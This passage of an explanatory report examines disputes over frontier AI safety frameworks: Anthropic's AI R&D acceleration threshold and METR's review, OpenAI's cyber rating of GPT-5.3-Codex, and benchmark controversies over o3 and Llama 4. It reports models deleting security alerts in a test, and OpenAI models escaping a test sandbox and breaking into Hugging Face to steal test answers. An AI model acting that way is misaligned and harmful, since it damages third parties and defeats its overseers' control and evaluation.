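Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.) Progress comes from growth in computing power as well as better algorithms, so if AI doubles overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles output, so a two- to threefold speed-up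 takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double progress today.

### How Anthropic rewrote the definition

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its test, which Williams and Freund quoted, was whether a model could bring about two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic kept this wording for 37 days.

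Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, and compared progress with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. Anthropic called this a minor update on its website and said it did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

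If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, those changes made it much harder to meet, since Cotra estimates that the necessary gain is about tenfold. In other ways they made it easier. Anthropic added replacement of its staff as another way to meet the threshold, and AI now only had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, whereas version 3.0 had required a determination that a model could cause it.

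The new baseline could have raised or lowered the threshold. Doubling the rate of progress takes more if progress without AI would be faster today than in 2018–2024, perhaps because companies have more researchers and computing power, and less if it would be slower. The new baseline is certainly harder to check. Outsiders can study what happened between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would progress today without AI, because nobody can observe that.

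Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, made this route strictly harder to meet. Anthropic added the second baseline, the fastest pace it had seen. It also required further acceleration to be likely, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

| Version | Test for acceleration | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | |
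| 3.1 (2 April) | Progress at double the rate expected without AI; more acceleration possible | Mixed, and harder to check |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Progress at double that rate and at double the fastest past rate; more acceleration likely | Harder to meet |

Anthropic explained the July change with an example. Suppose overall AI progress is steady or slowing, but Anthropic estimates that it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. AI may then only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, so there may be little reason to expect progress to speed up. Anthropic did not want to count this case because it intends the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems in a loop. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

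This is a reasonable argument about what the threshold is for, but a company in the situation Anthropic describes would already depend on AI for much of its research and would get no warning from this route of its policy. The timing was also awkward, because the change took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models, when one of the company's indicators was very close to a doubling. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change for that reason, and its estimate for July was just under two, so the older wording might have led to the same answer.

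### February: the right answer from weak evidence

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. The company relied on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public.

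METR reviewed that part of the report in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It mainly criticized the staff survey, saying that too few people had taken part, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and Anthropic's framing could have influenced the replies. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

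METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no". A single answer matters more in a small survey, and a "no" presumably supported Anthropic's conclusion, but METR did not suggest that the company had done it on purpose.

A deeper criticism was that Anthropic had focused on full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before reaching that point. METR recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators, which change before the effects of faster research appear in finished models.

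Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. But by May, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its published argument would have given little protection if the model had been more capable.

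### April to July: progress speeds up

In February, under the previous version of its policy, Anthropic had trouble confidently ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in April, was a harder case. Anthropic described "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores.

Analysts can judge whether such a leap belongs to a faster trend by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI that puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. Anthropic's internal version is called the AECI. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, picks a date when the trend may have changed (a breakpoint), and fits one line to the models before it and another to those after. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration. The second line often rests on only a few models, so moving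 the breakpoint by a few months can change the answer a lot.

*Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports an acceleration of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the breakpoint. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic still concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, because it attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

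The finding therefore depended more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size. METR later gave the finding some support, judging that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. But once the pace had roughly doubled, the measurement could no longer settle the matter, and Anthropic's answer depended on its staff's opinion about the cause.

In July, Anthropic assessed another model, Claude Opus 5, and found its research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

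### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, described the company as less convinced of this than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to measure further improvement in its models.

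Because those tests were of little use, Anthropic relied more on leading indicators, as METR had recommended. It wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors the same day that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

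Anthropic was less certain in the private report, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

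METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR did not say that they probably had, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

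Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, which is just under two, but it gave the wrong impression. Someone who reads that a company has not yet doubled its speed might imagine a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would probably be surprised to learn that the company considered a doubling plausible.

If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.4, as in the previous section's worked example, the chance that the true figure was two or more would be about 47%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but it would have had to be very confident of this to justify a plain "not yet".

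Confidentiality does not seem to explain the omission. Anthropic's sentence about plausibly exceeding two reveals no research method, and it became public in November, apparently through METR's review, from which Anthropic could have removed it. Perhaps the company had become more willing to disclose it by then. When writing the public version, Anthropic may also have thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of an estimate just under two, and not considered how it would sound to readers who hadn't seen the estimate.

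Anthropic also used a less cautious rule here than it had for biological weapons, where it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without first showing that the model had crossed the threshold. Under that earlier rule, a plausible doubling in July 2026 would have been enough to treat the threshold for automated research as reached. But version 3.4 applies only once Anthropic determines that its models have met one of the two tests, so the company could think it plausible that they had crossed the threshold and still report that they had not.

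The public learned of METR's view 83 days after the report came out and just over 16 weeks after the date it covered. The public might never have learned of that view. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. METR reviewed the report because it was already working at Anthropic on a broader project to produce its own estimate.

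### METR's own estimate

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

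Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass its tests. It is less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

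The main published measurement is the AECI. In METR's principal analysis, scores since October 2025 grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

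An acceleration of 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, while 2.9 would be far above the threshold. METR therefore could not base its judgment of "about twice" on the AECI alone, and also relied on other evidence, most of which the public has not seen.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later growth look too fast and mean that its true acceleration was lower than estimated. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for all developers would be the less reliable one and Anthropic's acceleration would still be near two.

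The estimated speed-up depends on which models are included, even among Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. The estimate reached 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

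A one-time jump in scores can look like a lasting acceleration for a while. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, and then one unusually good model adds an extra 10. Scores rise by 25 points that year, 1.67 times the old rate, but by 15 again the year after. The threshold concerns lasting acceleration, where the trend seems likely to accelerate further, so data from newer models helps tell the two apart.

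The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more likely, though a one-time jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph in several ways, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This was an informal analysis of a few data points, but METR's published data does not exclude it. If it is right, the lasting acceleration is substantial but less than a doubling of the growth rate.

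METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

The interviews show why. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's guess of ten, but people are poor judges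 of their own productivity, and an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR said much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Publishing it might therefore not have ended the argument, but it would have let other experts join in.

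Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### November: the answer changes

On 26 October, while METR was finishing its work, Anthropic filed its prospectus, which warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Zinner compared this passage with the versions in two later amendments.

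In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It was telling investors that its monitoring had already failed in the way it was warning about, though it did not say when. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. These changes were easy to miss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists the new safety text last in its summary of the amendment, after the company's revenue, loss and computing commitments.

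METR published its two documents three days later. The next day, Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said it had reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from observations of its current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's newsroom and policy page still carried no separate announcement two days later.

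In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the determination covers the pace of progress across models, including ones that do not yet exist. Version 3.0 defined the threshold by what "a model" could do, so it made sense to assess one model at a time. Since version 3.1, the acceleration route has been about a trend, so a developer could truthfully report that each of its models is below the threshold even if the trend as a whole crosses it.

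The difference affects what Anthropic has to do. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must obtain an outside review. The commitments to delay development also depend on highly capable models. Anthropic found that its progress had crossed the threshold but that its newest model had not, which left it unclear whether any of these duties applied.

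At least one commitment might apply before a model is finished. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so a determination based on expected models seems relevant. But a clear lead would be hard to establish while rivals are releasing strong models. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

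By April, Anthropic had already begun part of its planned response by launching the ambitious security research projects that its policy lists for this threshold. The determination therefore resembles the earlier ones on biological weapons, which the companies made when they could manage the consequences. The share sale also gave Anthropic a new legal reason to disclose what it expected.

### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold before it said so?

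Anthropic made a clear mistake with the survey answer in February, and by its own account it noticed at least one acceleration too late. Whether it should have declared the threshold met in July or October is a matter of judgment. The measurements are uncertain, and the policy can be read in two ways, so even people who accept all of METR's central figures can reach different answers.

Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise. Hiring and other changes account for the remaining 0.2, so the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI is therefore multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also conclude that METR's estimates imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI.

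Read literally, version 3.4 requires the pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and here it is only 1.7 times that. Cotra reads it differently. She compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which gives a ratio of about two, and then asks whether AI is a plausible cause. It clearly is, since AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

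Both readings have some support. The literal one follows the wording about what Anthropic would expect without AI. But the policy also includes a separate question about whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which would have little point if AI alone had to double the pace. The question makes more sense if other causes may contribute too. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles such questions and, with the chief executive, makes the final determination.

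METR's estimate also uses a slightly different baseline from the policy's. It compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which seems to have been relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch covering three generations of models, the ratio would be lower, but it is unclear from published data whether it did.

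The November determination is even harder to check because it depends on forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing forecasts for future models, among other material. In its filing, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic has published no figure for the November determination, so outsiders cannot compare it with the policy's wording and argue about whether it was close enough, as they can with the 1.97 from August.

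## What do other disputed results show?

The argument over Anthropic's acceleration was about how to interpret an uncertain estimate. Outsiders have challenged other developers over what a rule meant, whether a model's behaviour satisfied it, how a company obtained a score, which version of a model it tested, and why it had published no results. Two of the best-known cases involved public benchmarks, which companies use to advertise their models. No safety commitment depended on these benchmarks, so the two cases are evidence of how self-reported results go wrong, but they cannot show that a company evaded a threshold.

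| Case | What people disputed | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | The meaning of a rule | Safeguards required by a safety framework |
| Models in the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, July 2026) | Whether they met the definition of Critical | A halt to development |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Whether a limit on lying covered coding models | Permission to release the model |
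| Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | Whether older evaluations covered it | New safety evaluations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | A late safety report | Public knowledge of threshold results |
| o3 (OpenAI, December 2024) | A score on a mathematics test | No safety commitment |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, April 2025) | The version of the model behind a ranking | No safety commitment |

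### A rule with two readings

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests behind that decision, in which the model had to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, find and exploit flaws in web applications, and attack simulated networks from start to finish (the Cyber Range). OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary for High but not sufficient, and every earlier model had fallen short on at least one.

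GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. On the web test, which OpenAI uses to judge how consistently a model works, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out High capability, and switched on its safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

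The decision was cautious so far, but a High rating in cybersecurity also calls for protection against the model itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists, among the safeguards for that level, protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by the company's own staff and systems. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these protections. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

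OpenAI did not claim to have met the standard. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked their actions only afterwards, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It defended itself by reading the rule more narrowly, so that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

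Those three words do appear in the framework, in the column that describes the risk. A model that could work alone for long periods and also get past OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other danger. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it. If that risk requires two abilities, the safeguard may not be needed until a model has both.

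The text favours the critics, though. The column of safeguards contains no such condition. The entries for biology and AI self-improvement at the same level don't mention misalignment, so OpenAI seems to have singled out cybersecurity deliberately. A separate table covers long-range autonomy and suggests a misalignment report for any model that has this ability and is High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the cybersecurity entry would add little to that table.

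*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when version 2 was new, treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards. At that time, no one had a stake in how the rule was read. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also considered the wording unambiguous, and complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

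OpenAI could have updated the framework through its usual amendment procedure. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in a note near the end of the system card published with the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning, which would make the note a correction, or whether the note amended the framework without going through that procedure.

### How OpenAI measured autonomy

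Under OpenAI's interpretation, the outcome depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this ability, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the ability on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone.

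The system card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed none. This supports OpenAI, because the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without direction. But OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours.

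One Cyber Range scenario came close to the danger the disputed rule addresses. After the model set off too many alarms, the simulated network blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key left in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. Once OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed the scenario. The model had been told to attack the network, so the episode is evidence that it could do this, but not that it would choose to.

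Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research. Apollo's tasks were short and told the model to commit sabotage, so they did not measure autonomy either. But Apollo warned that such results may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

OpenAI also used two burdens of proof in the same document. It treated the model as over the threshold for hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had this ability. Without a robust test, OpenAI would have struggled to rule out long-range autonomy, so the rule it applied to hacking might well have led to the opposite answer. The safeguards against misuse were ready after months of work, while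 those against misalignment were not. This fits the pattern from 2025, when developers made positive findings once they could manage the consequences.

A later episode gives another reason to distrust the proxies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it. These failures suggest that OpenAI's tests at the time were poor at detecting problems that appear only when a model works alone for a long time. They do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because this was a different model.

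No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the dispute. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A ruling might not have been easy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, because those industries had decades to develop their practices. The more relevant finding is that the companies' wording is often too vague for anyone to determine whether they have kept their commitments.

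OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Did the July models reach Critical?

By then OpenAI faced a more serious challenge over whether one of its models had reached the Critical level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a locked-down test environment in July. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one, in which case OpenAI's framework required a halt to development. Tyler Johnston, founder of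 the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from a plain reading of the framework.

Johnston also raised the best argument on the other side. One of the two tests for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels". He said that the flaws in this incident may not have been severe enough, and that the definition might require something like control over the core of an operating system. A single break-in is also weak evidence about the "many" systems this test requires.

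But the other criterion requires only a new kind of attack on a hardened target, starting from a high-level goal. The models chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, as a way to do well on the test they were taking. The requirement of a high-level goal therefore seems easy to satisfy, but careful readers could disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new enough.

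OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, and said Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had therefore never designated the unreleased July model as Critical, but neither announcement explains why.

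In OpenAI's tests, Astra took over a hardened operating system, which is close to the kind of ability Johnston thought the definition might require. The July models may not have been able to do that, which could explain OpenAI's rating. If so, OpenAI had a reasonable case and could have made it publicly in two or three sentences.

The incident also revived the February dispute, because the July models had reportedly worked alone for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. According to OpenAI, later testing indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That result is reassuring about the products, but the break-in began inside OpenAI, and the February dispute was about protection there. In OpenAI's later simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards tried to break into surrounding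 systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

With Astra, OpenAI also applied protections against misalignment to its internal work. At the release, OpenAI said these included monitoring everything the model did and requiring a version to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. The critics therefore got much of what they had asked for in February, though OpenAI never accepted that its framework had required it then.

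The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August after the break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a separate investigation in California. Both investigations concern the break-in and OpenAI's safeguards, but neither is known to cover whether OpenAI rated its models correctly.

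### Two scores for o3

The best-known dispute was over a mathematics score unrelated to any safety threshold. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original and very difficult problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, built it in 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. That December, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored just over 25%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and two days later Epoch reported that it had scored about 10%.

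Epoch offered several explanations for the gap and did not accuse OpenAI of inventing its result. OpenAI might have let the model use more computing power for each problem, or given it better tools. OpenAI had said in December that the high score came from an especially generous setting, and its chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch later found. The public version of o3 was also a different model, which OpenAI had adjusted for speed and everyday use.

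The problems had also changed. Epoch thought that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. As a rough calculation, a score of 25% on the earlier set is 45 problems solved. If the newer set contained all 180 and the model failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 15.5% (45 of 290). Even in that extreme case, the change of problems would explain less than two-thirds of the drop from 25% to 10%. Computing power, tools or the change of model must explain the rest.

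OpenAI's relationship with Epoch made the gap look worse. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Under its contract, Epoch could not disclose this until about the time OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch later admitted it should have pushed harder to be open with them. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding back a separate set to check.

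No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company can benefit from access without training on the answers, because staff who can see the problems may choose prompts and settings that happen to suit them. The verbal promise does not address this, and the people who made it may not have thought of such choices as a form of bias.

Nobody withdrew either score, and each may accurately describe its own test. The argument has since lost its practical importance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

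A company's choice of which score to report can affect whether a model appears to cross a safety threshold. OpenAI wanted a high score for o3, while a developer hoping to stay below a threshold would prefer the lower one. If a safety rule had set a limit of 20% on this benchmark, o3 would have been over it based on the December score and under it based on the April score.

### A different model on the leaderboard

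LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into ratings, which companies like to quote. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put the model in second place. Meta's announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and when LMArena added it to the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd.

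LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena then tightened its rules. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist but did not run the Llama team, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit".

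Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was wider. They found that LMArena let some large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4.

This is the same kind of selection as running five analyses and reporting the lowest result, except that here the developer wants the highest. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated version would score, on average, about 20 points above its true level.

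LMArena objected that versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the top one is partly picking a better model, as it should. It also said that votes cast after release correct any rating that started too high by luck. Both points are fair, and they probably mean the bias was smaller than the critics feared. But new votes can correct a rating only if the company releases the version that earned it, which Meta had not done.

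Google's Deep Think update raised the opposite concern. Meta had advertised the rating of a version that did better than the one it released, while Google relied on safety evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro for a system that did much better than that model on at least one benchmark. Both companies could report their test results truthfully, and people could dispute only whether the results applied to the product. They could settle this for Maverick by downloading and trying the model, but for Deep Think they had to infer from Google's later releases which model it had been running on.

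### A report that came too late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April. Critics complained that the card contained very little about dangerous capabilities, and Google later added more.

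In the later documentation, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is just below the critical level. People outside the company had been using the model for weeks before they could learn this. Google had not hidden a crossing of the critical level itself, and it may have completed all the relevant tests before the release.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise that it and other developers had made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to report on the risks of their models. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments, and no organization was responsible for deciding who was right.

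Much of the disagreement was about the word "experimental". Google treated the label as a reason to publish later, but critics thought it made no difference because anyone could use the model. If a company decides when to apply such a label and what it means, it also decides when its duty to report begins.

xAI was late in a different way. It had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but its first version, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher notes that the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline that xAI had accepted. Until then, nobody could say whether an xAI model had crossed a threshold, because there was hardly anything to cross.

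When a developer reports its results late, outsiders have a harder time finding any other errors. Epoch could question OpenAI's score on FrontierMath because OpenAI had announced it, and METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had described it in a risk report. Outsiders could not at first question the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had not yet reported them.

### Which disputes come to light

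All of these cases became public because outsiders had something to check. Epoch could rerun a benchmark it owned, and anyone could download Maverick. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system card and framework line by line. The July case became public because the models had broken into another company, which would have been hard to keep secret.

Outsiders usually have much less evidence to examine when a test measures dangerous capabilities. The developer keeps the tasks private, often for good reasons, and may run them on a model that the public never sees. If a developer discarded an alarming result because it blamed a faulty grader, there may be no public record of it. Nobody can therefore calculate from seven disputes how often developers misjudge their thresholds, because seven could be close to the true total or a small fraction of it.

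The disputes are also weak evidence about which companies behave worst. OpenAI appears in three of the seven cases, but it releases many models and publishes long system cards that critics can draw on. For example, most of the evidence against OpenAI's position on autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex came from OpenAI's own document. The same accusation would have been much harder to make against a company that published very little.

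Precise rules also make a developer easier to challenge. A developer that promises to act "as appropriate" can hardly ever break its promise, and Stelling and colleagues found such language in most of the frameworks they studied. Critics could challenge xAI over Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had written down a limit of 50%.

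## What can outside evaluators see, test and publish?

The critics in these disputes mostly worked from public documents and released models. Developers give a few organisations more access, letting them test unreleased models, read internal reports and question staff. These organisations are the main outside check on the measurements behind a safety framework. How much they can correct depends on their role, what the developer shows them and what they may publish.

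### Testing, reviewing, checking and deciding

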